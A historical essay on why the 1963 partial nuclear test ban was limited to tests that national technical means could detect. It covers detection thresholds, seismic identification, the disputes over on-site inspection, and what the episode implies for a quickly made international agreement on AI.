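# Why fast arms control agreements limited themselves to what national technical means could verify

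## The claim, and what national technical means are

On 5 August 1963 the foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty in Moscow that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders. The treaty came less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought Washington and Moscow close to war. A few weeks before the signing, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a direct communication link, the "hotline".

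Diplomats worked on a test ban for eight years from May 1955, then negotiated the treaty's text within ten days, between 15 and 25 July 1963, according to the State Department history reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. An earlier conference, which opened in Geneva in 1958, failed because the sides could not agree on verification procedures, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*. The delegations in Moscow left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without on-site inspections, and banned all others.

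The difficulty of checking also made the treaty broader in one respect. It bans weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments, including explosions for peaceful purposes. Acting Secretary of State George Ball explained to President Kennedy that without additional controls it would be difficult to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test.

### The argument

From this episode comes an argument about arms control in general, which some people now extend to artificial intelligence:

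1. Agreements that governments reached quickly after a crisis covered only what each side could check for itself.
2. They covered only that because the governments could not agree on inspection in the time they had.
3. A quickly made agreement on AI would face the same limit.

Premise 1 is a historical claim that anyone can check against the agreements. The causal claim in premise 2 is harder to establish. Washington and Moscow had argued about inspection for years before 1963, so a sceptic can reply that they could not have agreed on it however long they negotiated. If the sceptic is right, the test ban was still narrow because it lacked inspection, but haste was not why it lacked inspection, and more time would not by itself get AI negotiators a broader agreement. Applying the argument to AI also requires that, as with nuclear tests, some of the work of building AI systems can be detected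 from abroad and some cannot.

All of this hangs on what it means for a state to check something for itself.

### Verification and the ways of doing it

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement, and monitoring means gathering that evidence. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, separates five parts of a verification regime: the treaty's wording, monitoring, analysis of the data, evaluation, and resolution of disputes. She calls evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". A satellite image may show a new missile silo, but political leaders decide whether a silo of that size breaks the treaty and whether the breach is large enough to act on. Other definitions treat monitoring as part of verification, including one by a panel of government experts that UNIDIR, the United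 Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes. The distinction is useful because governments can disagree about what the readings mean even when the instruments work perfectly.

SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, ranks monitoring techniques by how intrusive they are, from remote sensing to unlimited inspection. Three terms cover most of that range.

- **National technical means** are a state's own instruments for watching another state without entering its territory, such as satellites, seismometers, air sampling and signals interception.
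- **A cooperative measure** is a step by which the monitored state makes checking easier, such as declaring data or leaving equipment in view.
- **On-site inspection** is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place on the inspected state's territory.

A government in a hurry needs means of verification that already exist when the crisis breaks. Woolf points out that the United States and Russia would run their national technical means with or without a treaty, because they want the intelligence, whereas inspections operate only where a treaty provides for them. SIPRI's *The technology of verification* describes the instruments of arms control as exactly those of military intelligence, with verification as the "junior partner".

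Inspections, by contrast, require the parties to negotiate who may go where, on what evidence, and who can refuse. In the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would ban underground tests as well, the section on inspections runs to 34 paragraphs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an article-by-article commentary, describes the long dispute behind one of them. Some delegations wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's executive council voted to stop it, and others wanted it to wait for a vote in favour. They settled on requiring 30 affirmative votes within 96 hours of the request. The 1972 treaty that first dealt with national technical means covered them in only three short paragraphs, though the comparison is a little unfair because a treaty open to every state needs more procedure than a treaty between two.

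### The 1972 clauses

That was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with the SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles. (SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.) Article XII of the ABM Treaty, in the text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), has three parts:

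- Each party is to check the other's compliance with its own "national technical means of verification", and must respect international law in doing so.
- Each party undertakes not to interfere with the other's national technical means. Promises of this kind are known as non-interference clauses.
- Each party undertakes not to use deliberate concealment that impedes them. The duty does not extend to changing current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could presumably keep the roof.

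Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats these duties for offensive missiles (reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Article XIII of the ABM Treaty set up a joint commission where the two sides could raise compliance questions, including unintended interference. The State Department's account, in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, mentions intensive research into how to verify limits without access to the other side's territory. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting national technical means and banning interference with them.

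Neither agreement defines "national technical means", though the drafters were precise enough elsewhere to limit a permitted radar complex around a capital to three kilometres in diameter. Three later US–Soviet treaties also leave the term undefined. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* gives reasons on both sides. American officials did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems with Moscow, and an incomplete list might have removed protection from anything it omitted. By American negotiators' accounts, the Soviet Union would not recognise US listening posts in third countries, and Washington would not accept a definition that excluded them. Leaving the term undefined avoided a long argument and left room for new technology, but a method that one side does not recognise falls outside the promise not to interfere.

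The 1963 treaty has no verification article. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it as "understood" that each party may check compliance by its own national technical means, a term that dates from 1972. The term fits what governments did in 1963 well enough, but none of them had yet promised not to interfere with another's instruments. The Soviet Union had only just begun to tolerate satellite photography. SIPRI dates the change to 1963, when the Soviet Union dropped its objections without explanation or formal agreement, at a time when both it and the United States were anxious to reduce tension after the Cuban missile crisis.

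### Where the definition strains

Under this definition, a source counts as national technical means if it is a technical instrument, the state owns or runs it, and it works from outside the other side's territory. Plenty of useful evidence comes from sources that meet only some of these conditions.

A commercial satellite photographs a country from outside its territory, but it belongs to a company. Ownership has mattered to treaty drafters. In the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, the clause covers "national or multinational" technical means. According to a commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, NATO allies asked for "multinational" to make clear that states could operate such systems jointly. The wording does not mention commercial systems. A government may buy a company's images and use them as evidence,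 but it is doubtful that a non-interference clause would protect the company's satellite.

A defector's report does not count as national technical means because its source is a person. It may be the best evidence a government gets, but no government will promise to leave the other side's informants alone.

Customs data can be collected with or without a rival's cooperation. A state needs no one's permission to count the machine parts its own firms ship to a rival, but its own export records are hardly an instrument for watching anybody. If the rival hands over its import figures, that is a cooperative measure, and the accuracy of the figures depends on the rival's honesty.

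Whether a seismometer counts as national technical means depends on where it stands. It does when a state runs it on its own territory, and the American reading of the 1996 treaty in the Federation of American Scientists commentary explicitly names nationally owned sensors. A seismometer in the other country falls into a different category because it depends on the consent of the host, which has to let it in and can have it removed. Woolf groups such sensors with on-site inspection, though "cooperative measure" fits better because the device works without anyone visiting.

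For this argument, therefore, a state can "check for itself" whatever it can learn without the other side's permission. Most of that comes from national technical means, and the rest comes from bought images, informants and the state's own trade records. The other side can still disrupt a source that doesn't need its permission. For example, U.S. listening posts in third countries picked up telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight, without Soviet permission, but the Soviet Union began encrypting it in the mid-1970s.

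### What the treaty data add

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre have coded arms control agreements in a database, the second version of which holds 128 agreements (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used part of the database in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They report that all 10 non-interference clauses and all 7 bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. The parties carry out inspections themselves 95% of the time in bilateral treaties, while multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution in 47.4% of cases.

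The result on non-interference clauses fits 1972, when two rivals with comparable satellites each wanted its own left alone, but it is wrong about treaties in general. The conventional forces treaty of 1990 had 22 parties and contains both a non-interference clause and a ban on concealment. It could be called two-sided in spirit, since its parties fell into two groups and its rules restricted inspections within a group. The 1996 test ban, however, is open to all states and also forbids interference with national technical means, although it has yet to enter into force. The Alva Myrdal Centre's own collection includes the text, as *CTBT*, so the discrepancy probably comes from how the coders classified clauses. The discrepancy matters for AI because Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a multilateral AI treaty that did not obstruct national technical means would be novel. Negotiators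 put a non-interference rule in the 1996 treaty over the objections of states that expected the countries with the best instruments to use them in a discriminatory way.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the database, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they are verified. The highest scores go to the nuclear arms treaties START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and INF (53.74), all between Washington and Moscow, followed by the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). The Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, scores 13.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons average about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there are so many exceptions that the team puts more emphasis on politics, because two equal rivals can each demand strict checks from the other. The scores depend on weights that the team chose, and both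 analyses came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, so the decimals are not very reliable.

Neither team sorted the treaties by how soon they followed a crisis, so the data show where strong verification appears but not whether haste prevents it.

### What counts as fast

A fast agreement is one that governments concluded within a year of a crisis and justified by citing that crisis. Both conditions are necessary because almost any treaty follows some crisis. The hotline easily meets both. The test ban meets the time limit, but the governments that made it also wanted to stop radioactive fallout and had been trying to since the 1950s, so the crisis was at most one reason among several. Its speed also depends on the starting point. The test ban took ten days from the opening of the Moscow talks, under ten months from the missile crisis, and eight years from the first negotiations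 in May 1955.

Negotiating quickly to meet a summit date is different from negotiating quickly out of fear, because the governments set the deadline themselves. The SALT I agreements ended two and a half years of talks at the Moscow summit of May 1972. At another Moscow summit, on 3 July 1974, the two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons and did not enter into force until December 1990. Neither is a fast agreement in the sense that the argument needs, but both are useful for comparison. SALT I weakens the case for blaming haste, since it still relied on national technical means after two and a half years of talks.

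### Terms for AI

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times that of GPT-2. Inference is running a trained model to answer questions or do tasks. An AI data centre houses the specialised chips for training and inference, along with their power supply and cooling. Belfield estimated that a centre able to carry out the largest run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people.

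## Which nuclear tests could be detected from outside in 1963

In late August 1963, while the Senate was considering the test ban, Roswell Gilpatric, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's deputy, told the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee how small a nuclear explosion the United States could detect. His *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)* was top secret, so he presumably had less reason than a public witness to overstate the case for the treaty.

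Gilpatric gave his thresholds in kilotons (kt). One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The thresholds for the atmosphere and space are the yields at which the American network had a 60 to 90% chance of detecting an explosion (noticing that something had happened) and identifying it (establishing that it was nuclear). The thresholds for the oceans and underground are for detection only. Gilpatric warned that none of these limits is sharp, and that a violator who wanted a good chance of escaping would have to test at a much lower yield.

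The space figures below come from the State Department's *Programmed and Augmented Capabilities of AEDS to Detect and Identify Nuclear Tests* (1963), a table that belongs with the letter. AEDS, the Atomic Energy Detection System, was the American network.

| Environment | Signal | Instrument | Approximate threshold, August 1963 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, up to 10 km | Pressure wave, radio pulse, radioactive debris | Microphones, radio antennas, air sampling | 5 kt over the Soviet Union and China; 200–500 kt in the worst-covered remote areas | Large tests far from any station |
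| Oceans | Sound in water, passing into the seabed | Seismometers | 0.5 kt near the Soviet Union and China; 0.5–10 kt in remote oceans | Proving that the explosion was nuclear |
| Underground | Seismic waves | Seismometers | 1 kt in granite; 10–20 kt in dry, loose sediment | Telling explosions from earthquakes |
| Outer space | X-rays, gamma rays, neutrons; disturbance of the upper atmosphere | Ground-based radio and electrical instruments; satellites not yet in orbit | Planned for mid-1964: 1–100 kt, out to 1 million km, on the Soviet and Chinese side of the Earth | Network unfinished; tests in deep space |

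### The atmosphere

A nuclear explosion in the open air produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse, a flash of light and a cloud of radioactive debris. By 1958 the US Air Force had stations around the Soviet Union to record most of these effects. Lay sent the Air Force's description of the stations to the National Security Council (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, 1958).

Ten acoustic stations, two of them British, recorded the pressure wave from a nuclear explosion. They were in places such as Japan, Turkey, Eritrea and Greenland. Each had four microphones at the corners of a square six to ten miles wide. The wave reached the corners at slightly different times, which gave its direction, and the stations' combined records located the explosion to within about 100 miles. To keep out wind noise, the Air Force joined each microphone to a 1,000-foot pipe with an opening every five feet.

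The radio pulse was harder to use because lightning produces very similar pulses, and the stations recorded millions of them. Analysts searched the radio film only after another method had given them an approximate time for the explosion. They could then use the film to determine the time to within a twentieth of a second. They calculated the height of the explosion by comparing that time with the moment the shock hit the ground, which they knew from seismic records.

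Debris could prove that a nuclear explosion had occurred, because nothing in nature resembles fresh fission products in an air sample. The Air Force also used these products to work out what it could about the bomb's design. The flash was of little use at long range because its light does not reach ground stations beyond the horizon. Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023) dates the first American satellites with light sensors for watching the Earth's atmosphere to 1967.

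The Air Force might fail to collect debris from tests above about 10 km. The network was also built to watch the Soviet Union, so a test of several hundred kilotons in a remote part of the Southern Hemisphere could have escaped it. Gilpatric thought more ground stations could lower the detection threshold in remote areas to about 40 kilotons, but he also counted on the Soviet Union having trouble running a useful secret test so far from home. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy* had reported a similar view from a panel of scientists in March 1961. The panel thought intelligence agencies had quite a good chance of noticing distant tests, because an expedition abroad would lose the protection of Soviet internal security.

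### The oceans

Sound carries far in seawater, so hydrophones (underwater microphones) can pick up a small explosion across an ocean. In 1963 the American network relied on seismometers, which recorded the shock after it passed into the seabed. The network did not yet have a hydroacoustic system, but Gilpatric described hydrophones as a possible addition that would detect explosions of a small fraction of a kiloton in most of the open oceans, down to about 3,000 feet.

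The network was also worse at identifying underwater tests than at detecting them. Gilpatric wrote that adding a means of sampling seawater for debris would permit identification, which implies that the network had none. The United States could collect samples on the high seas without Soviet permission, because those waters are open to everyone. Fisk's panel noted that a violator could make sampling much harder by testing under the polar ice or so deep that the debris never reached the surface.

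### Why underground tests differed

When a bomb explodes deep enough underground, its debris stays there. The explosion still sends out seismic waves, but earthquakes produce them too.

The first fully contained underground test was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in Nevada in September 1957. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the seismology behind the test ban talks, reports that the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that the signal had travelled no more than 250 miles (400 km). After seismologists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 km, based on a record from Alaska. But over 24 hours the Alaskan record showed many other tremors of about the same size, and around ten earthquakes as large as Rainier happen worldwide every day.

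In the years before the treaty, experts had essentially one accepted test for telling underground explosions from earthquakes, called "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. A clear downward first movement therefore marked an event as an earthquake. Upward movements proved much less, because background noise could easily hide the downward ones. Fisk's panel concluded that there was "no known way to identify an underground nuclear explosion by its seismic signals alone". Stations could only rule out some of the earthquakes, and any remaining event might have been an explosion.

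Distance also made detection harder. Seismic waves are strong out to about 1,000 km, weak or absent between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 km, and strong again beyond that. For much of the Soviet Union, stations close enough to receive the strongest signals would have had to be on Soviet territory.

An underground nuclear test could be detected from far away and still be mistaken for an earthquake. In December 1961, stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected Gnome, a 3-kiloton American explosion in a New Mexico salt formation. The seismic data put its depth at about 130 km, but the bomb had been about 350 metres down. An analyst who trusted the seismic figure would have called the explosion an earthquake, because nobody can drill to 130 km.

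Large tests in regions with few earthquakes were easier to detect. On 2 February 1962 the Soviet Union conducted an underground test of 40 to 50 kilotons in one such region, eastern Kazakhstan, and the US Atomic Energy Commission announced it the same day.

### The network the experts designed in 1958

Scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and six other countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958, at the Conference of Experts, to design a control system that could detect violations of a ban on all nuclear tests. They had data from only one contained underground explosion, Rainier.

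The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that detecting and identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a plan from William Penney, the head of the British delegation, for 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the conference found that such a system could detect and identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons.

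That finding assumed on-site inspection. Penney expected the network alone to identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to 1 kiloton. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. The network also needed posts inside the countries it watched, and the version the United States later proposed included 21 in the Soviet Union. The Western experts did not want the host country to run these posts, because swapping a few wires could make an upward first motion appear as a downward one on the record. The experts in Geneva had therefore designed a system that, unlike national technical means, needed access to the territory of the country being watched.

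### New data and the "big hole"

New data undermined the 1–5 kiloton claim within six months. In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests in Nevada, which included eight underground explosions, two of which gave useful seismic data. American seismologists concluded that an explosion of a given yield made a smaller tremor than they had thought. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so an explosion of that yield could be confused with many more natural events. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the network would identify 90% of events only from about 20 kilotons up, instead of 5. (The National Academies put the change at about a factor of two.) The Soviet side objected that the Americans had used different seismometers from those the conference had specified. Its stronger objection was that fewer than thirty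 of the stations were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then worked out how a country could muffle a test by firing the bomb in a very large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Normally an explosion crushes the rock around it and drives a strong wave outward. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to deform the rock permanently, so much less energy leaves as a seismic wave. Latter calculated that the signal could fall by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion.

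Estimates of the muffling factor varied widely. A panel that the president's science adviser set up in 1959 thought ten was realistic. American experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the theory but gave a factor below 300, and in March 1963 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress it could be 200. Fisk's panel used 300. On that assumption, an improved version of the Geneva network that had a 50 percent chance of locating an ordinary explosion of about one kiloton could miss a muffled one of 150 to 420 kilotons. The panel acknowledged that it had not considered whether anyone could build the cavity or how much it would cost.

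Building a cavity to muffle a nuclear test turned out to be hard. In 1962 the United States planned one for an explosion of just 100 tons and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction, even though it was not trying to keep the project secret. A violator could instead test in loose, dry sediment, which weakened the signal to about a fourteenth of its strength in granite, but the explosion would probably leave a visible crater.

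### How many tremors stayed ambiguous

Every unidentified event could be a suspected violation, so the number of them each year mattered. Estimates of that number changed by more than a factor of ten within five years.

| Estimate | Size of event | Area | Unidentified events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1958 (in Lay) | 1 kt or more | Soviet Union and China | About 300 |
| US Air Force, 1958 (in Lay) | 5 kt or more | Soviet Union and China | 35 |
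| Conference of Experts, 1958 | About 5 kt | All continents | 20–100 |
| Romney, 1959 | 5 kt | World | 700–3,000 |
| Romney, 1959 | 5 kt | Soviet Union and China | 100–500 |
| Fisk panel, 1961 | 5 kt or more | Soviet Union | 130–180 |
| American research data, 1962 | Magnitude 4.75 or more | Soviet Union | 10–15 |
| Hearings in Congress, March 1963 | Magnitude 4.0 or more | Soviet Union | 75 |
| Later experience, by the early 1970s (in Richards and Zavales) | 5 kt | Soviet Union and China | About 0 |

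The rows are not strictly comparable because they assume different networks and sizes. American experts at the time equated magnitude 4.75 with about 20 kilotons and magnitude 4.0 with 2 or 3 kilotons. Fisk's panel thought its numbers could be wrong by at least a factor of two in either direction. It expected to cut its figure to between 46 and 60 by moving the Soviet posts closer to the earthquake zones.

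Much of the drop after 1959 came from more accurate earthquake counts. Early estimates, based on records from 1932 and 1936, put the Soviet Union at 600 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0. Better records reduced that to about 170. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Newsletter*, reported how the 170 would divide if the United States relied on national stations alone. Twenty would be definite earthquakes, 75 would show some sign of being earthquakes, and 75 would stay unidentified. That is about one unidentified event every five days, although some would be in places where a secret test was implausible, such as under deep water.

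Romney's figure for the Soviet Union and China turned out to be wrong by hundreds of events a year. Negotiators did not know this in 1963, and the doubt about underground tests was reasonable given the evidence they had.

### Outer space, the hard case

According to FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history of the negotiations, both sides agreed that their existing systems could adequately police a ban in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The American documents do not support this for outer space.

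Space has no air to carry a pressure wave from a nuclear test, and the debris disperses where no aircraft can collect it. The bomb releases much of its energy as X-rays, along with gamma rays and neutrons, all of which a satellite can record directly. The atmosphere blocks the X-rays, so ground stations can detect the test only through its indirect effects.

Fisk's panel wrote in March 1961 that the American system had "essentially no capability" above 30 to 50 km, and that even megaton explosions at extreme altitudes would go undetected. By the hearings of March 1963, researchers had better ground-based methods. One used very-low-frequency radio waves, which bounce off the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. A nuclear explosion changes that layer within about 100 microseconds, shifting the timing of the reflected wave. A solar flare does the same over minutes,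 so the two are easy to tell apart. Another method used two terminals in the ground, several thousand feet apart, to detect currents that an explosion induces by distorting the Earth's magnetic field.

In a letter written less than three weeks after the signing, Gilpatric described the network's existing capability only for explosions below 10 km. For higher explosions, he described what it would be able to detect by the end of the fiscal year, in June 1964. Even then, the detection threshold in remote areas would range from 100 kilotons to a megaton or more for most altitudes up to 10,000 km.

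He wrote that the government had not decided whether to use satellites. The U.S. Space Force records that the Atomic Energy Commission flew experimental detectors on satellites in 1961 and 1962. The first two Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions in space, were launched on 16 October 1963, six days after the treaty entered into force. Their main purpose, according to Sandia Lab News, was to find out whether satellites could detect such explosions. The New Zealand Press Association's *Satellites To Detect Tests In Space* listed ten X-ray detectors, six gamma-ray detectors and a neutron detector among their sensors. The Air Force placed the two satellites far apart so that natural radiation would be unlikely to reach both and cause a false alarm.

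Even a working satellite system would have had limits. Fisk's panel thought a signal from space could give only a strong presumption of a nuclear explosion, and estimated that a 100-to-200-pound shield around the bomb would cut the range for detecting a megaton test from about 200 million km to about 3 million km.

### Whether the ban went further than the instruments

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in space at any distance, including distances at which they could not be detected. Earlier American proposals had tried to avoid this. In April 1959 President Eisenhower offered to ban only tests that the parties could police, which he took to mean those in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. An American draft of early 1960 would have banned tests in space only out to the distance at which detection was feasible.

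Senator Thomas Dodd, an opponent of the test ban, complained in March 1963 that the United States could not detect tests of any size in outer space. That was roughly true in 1961, but by 1963 it left out the new ground-based methods. McNamara told the Senate in August that a megaton test would have to be more than 20 million miles away to have a good chance of escaping a ground-based system. He may have had the finished network in mind, since Gilpatric's letter shows that it was still incomplete. His better argument, as Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reported it, was that although the Soviet Union might get away with a test in deep space, it would need years of preparation and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for each success.

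The United States accepted a ban it could not yet fully check because it thought cheating would be slow and expensive, and it expected better instruments soon. Arms controllers call verification "adequate" when a government decides to accept the remaining uncertainty about cheating. The United States could also get better at detecting tests in space by launching satellites, which did not require Soviet consent, whereas most experts in 1963 thought that reliably identifying underground tests required stations or inspectors inside the Soviet Union. Premise 1 is therefore too strong. The ban covered what the United States could check for itself, or expected to be able to check soon, given that a cheat had cheaper options.

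All these figures describe American instruments. The Soviet side mainly offered assertions. Premier Nikolai Bulganin said in 1956 that no country could explode a nuclear bomb without other countries recording it, and Soviet negotiators said much the same of underground tests in 1962. Their confidence about detecting tests in space is therefore weak evidence of what their instruments could do.

Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. As of about 2000 to 2002, the main seismic network of the 1996 test ban treaty could detect events in Eurasia and North America down to about magnitude 3.25, which corresponds to well under a kiloton for an unmuffled explosion.

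## Why on-site inspection was the obstacle to a full test ban

Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to verify a ban on underground tests, but Moscow would not admit as many as Washington asked for. The two governments had argued about this since 1958. The United States and Britain proposed something close to a ban on all but underground tests three times before the Soviet Union agreed.

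### The offers

The talks began under a moratorium, a pause in testing that relied on each side's promise. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, offered to stop if the United States and Britain did the same. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the pause began seven months later, after "many hurried tests", and lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

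The American diplomat James Goodby writes that the idea of leaving out underground tests came up soon after the talks opened. Soviet officials had their own version, a treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans plus a moratorium on underground tests. So the Soviets would accept a ban limited to those three environments, but they objected to one that left the Americans free to test underground.

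The sequence below comes mostly from two accounts written for the treaty's tenth anniversary. Bechhoefer, a former State Department officer, wrote *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (1973), and Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty* appeared in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

| Date | Who offered | Tests to ban | On-site inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | United States, Britain | Atmosphere, under water | None | Moscow refused |
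| February 1960 | United States | All except small underground tests | None, according to Delcoigne | No agreement |
| September 1961 | Kennedy and Macmillan | Partial ban | None | Moscow refused |
| 27 August 1962 | United States, Britain | All | Required | Moscow refused |
| 27 August 1962 | United States, Britain | Atmosphere, space, under water | None | Moscow refused |
| December 1962 | Khrushchev | All | Two or three a year | Washington wanted more |
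| Early 1963 | United States | All | Seven a year | Moscow refused |
| 2 July 1963 | Khrushchev | Atmosphere, space, under water | None | Signed on 5 August |

The 1960 entry is doubtful because Delcoigne describes that offer as involving no inspection, which is hard to reconcile with what American experts then believed about identifying underground explosions.

On 27 August 1962 the Western governments proposed two draft treaties. The comprehensive draft required seismic stations on Soviet soil and inspections of suspicious tremors, as the arms control specialist Pierce Corden notes. The limited draft already contained most of the wording that the ministers signed a year later, including the rule about debris crossing borders. Without that rule, a government might have exploded a bomb under a thin layer of soil and called the test underground.

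The Soviet delegate rejected the limited draft without disputing that wording. He objected that underground tests would let the United States keep improving its weapons, and he implied that the Soviet Union would then keep testing in the atmosphere. In July 1963 the negotiators in Moscow added a ban on peaceful explosions and a promise not to encourage other countries' tests. Because they started from a text like this, it is less remarkable that they finished in ten days.

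After the missile crisis, the Soviet Union first moved towards the broader treaty. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that it might accept a test ban with two or three inspections a year. Talks resumed in January but stalled at once over inspection. A larger conference in Geneva got no further in the spring, although Washington lowered its demand to seven inspections. On 10 June Kennedy announced high-level talks in Moscow, still on a comprehensive ban. Four days later Khrushchev repeated that he would not permit inspections. On 2 July he said that Western insistence on them had made an underground ban impossible, and he accepted the limited treaty, which the ministers signed 34 days later.

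### Why Moscow accepted what it had refused

Western governments could offer a limited test ban without inspection because they could check compliance from outside the Soviet Union. But atmospheric tests were about as easy to detect in August 1962 as in July 1963, so something other than verifiability must explain why Moscow accepted a limited treaty in 1963 after rejecting such treaties in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

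Michael Wright, a British delegate at the Geneva talks from 1959 to 1962, attributed the Soviet acceptance of a partial ban to the Cuban missile crisis. His article, printed alongside Delcoigne's, calls this change of mind after three refusals "a sequel of Cuba." He had seen the refusals but was less well placed to know what changed Soviet minds in 1963. His explanation also has to account for the eight months between the crisis and Khrushchev's acceptance, when Moscow offered a few inspections and then withdrew the offer. Perhaps the crisis made both leaders want an agreement, and they settled for a partial ban when they couldn't agree on a full one.

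Domestic politics is another possible explanation, since Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. New leaders cannot explain this case, because Khrushchev, Kennedy and Macmillan were all in office both when the offer failed and when it succeeded.

Some people on both sides also wanted to keep testing. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, holds that their pressure ended the moratorium and shaped the 1963 treaty. A ban that permitted underground tests suited weapons designers whether or not anyone could have verified a wider one, so verification alone may not explain the treaty's limits.

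### What Moscow thought inspectors would see

Soviet negotiators accepted in principle that checking a test ban might take more than seismometers, but they wanted inspections to be voluntary and regarded compulsory ones as espionage. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) presents a theory of arms control built around fears of this kind, and its online appendix collects the documents behind the theory.

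A top secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 attributed Soviet opposition to on-site inspection mainly to military vulnerability. Inspectors visiting the site of a tremor could bring back information on targets, which would help the United States plan a strike against Soviet forces. The paper's secondary explanation was that Soviet leaders objected to any authority on their territory that they did not control.

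Soviet fears that inspectors would spy were close to what the Americans hoped for. In a 1951 estimate on a proposed census of both sides' armed forces, the CIA expected inspectors to pick up "collateral" information about economic conditions, weapon quality and standards of training. It thought the United States would gain more of this information because Soviet society was so closed, although it expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" in atomic research.

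A test ban would also have left every existing weapon in place. According to SIPRI, the Soviets believed that checks on military activity without disarmament amounted to spying. Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without adequate control. In 1959 Moscow accepted inspection in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect, which suggests that it objected to inspectors because of where they would go.

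But Soviet policy was not consistent. Wright recalls that Moscow once accepted Western control posts on its territory and later rejected even neutral ones. The United States may not always have been sincere either. According to Coe and Vaynman, it sometimes proposed inspections during the Cold War that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

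### What the Senate required

The US Senate can approve a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it. No rule set the number of inspections a test ban had to include, so Kennedy's negotiators had to guess what sceptical senators would accept.

Support was clearest for a partial ban. At the end of May 1963, 34 senators, about half the number needed to approve a treaty in a full Senate, proposed a resolution urging one. They wanted the United States to stop testing in the atmosphere and under water even if the Soviet Union refused.

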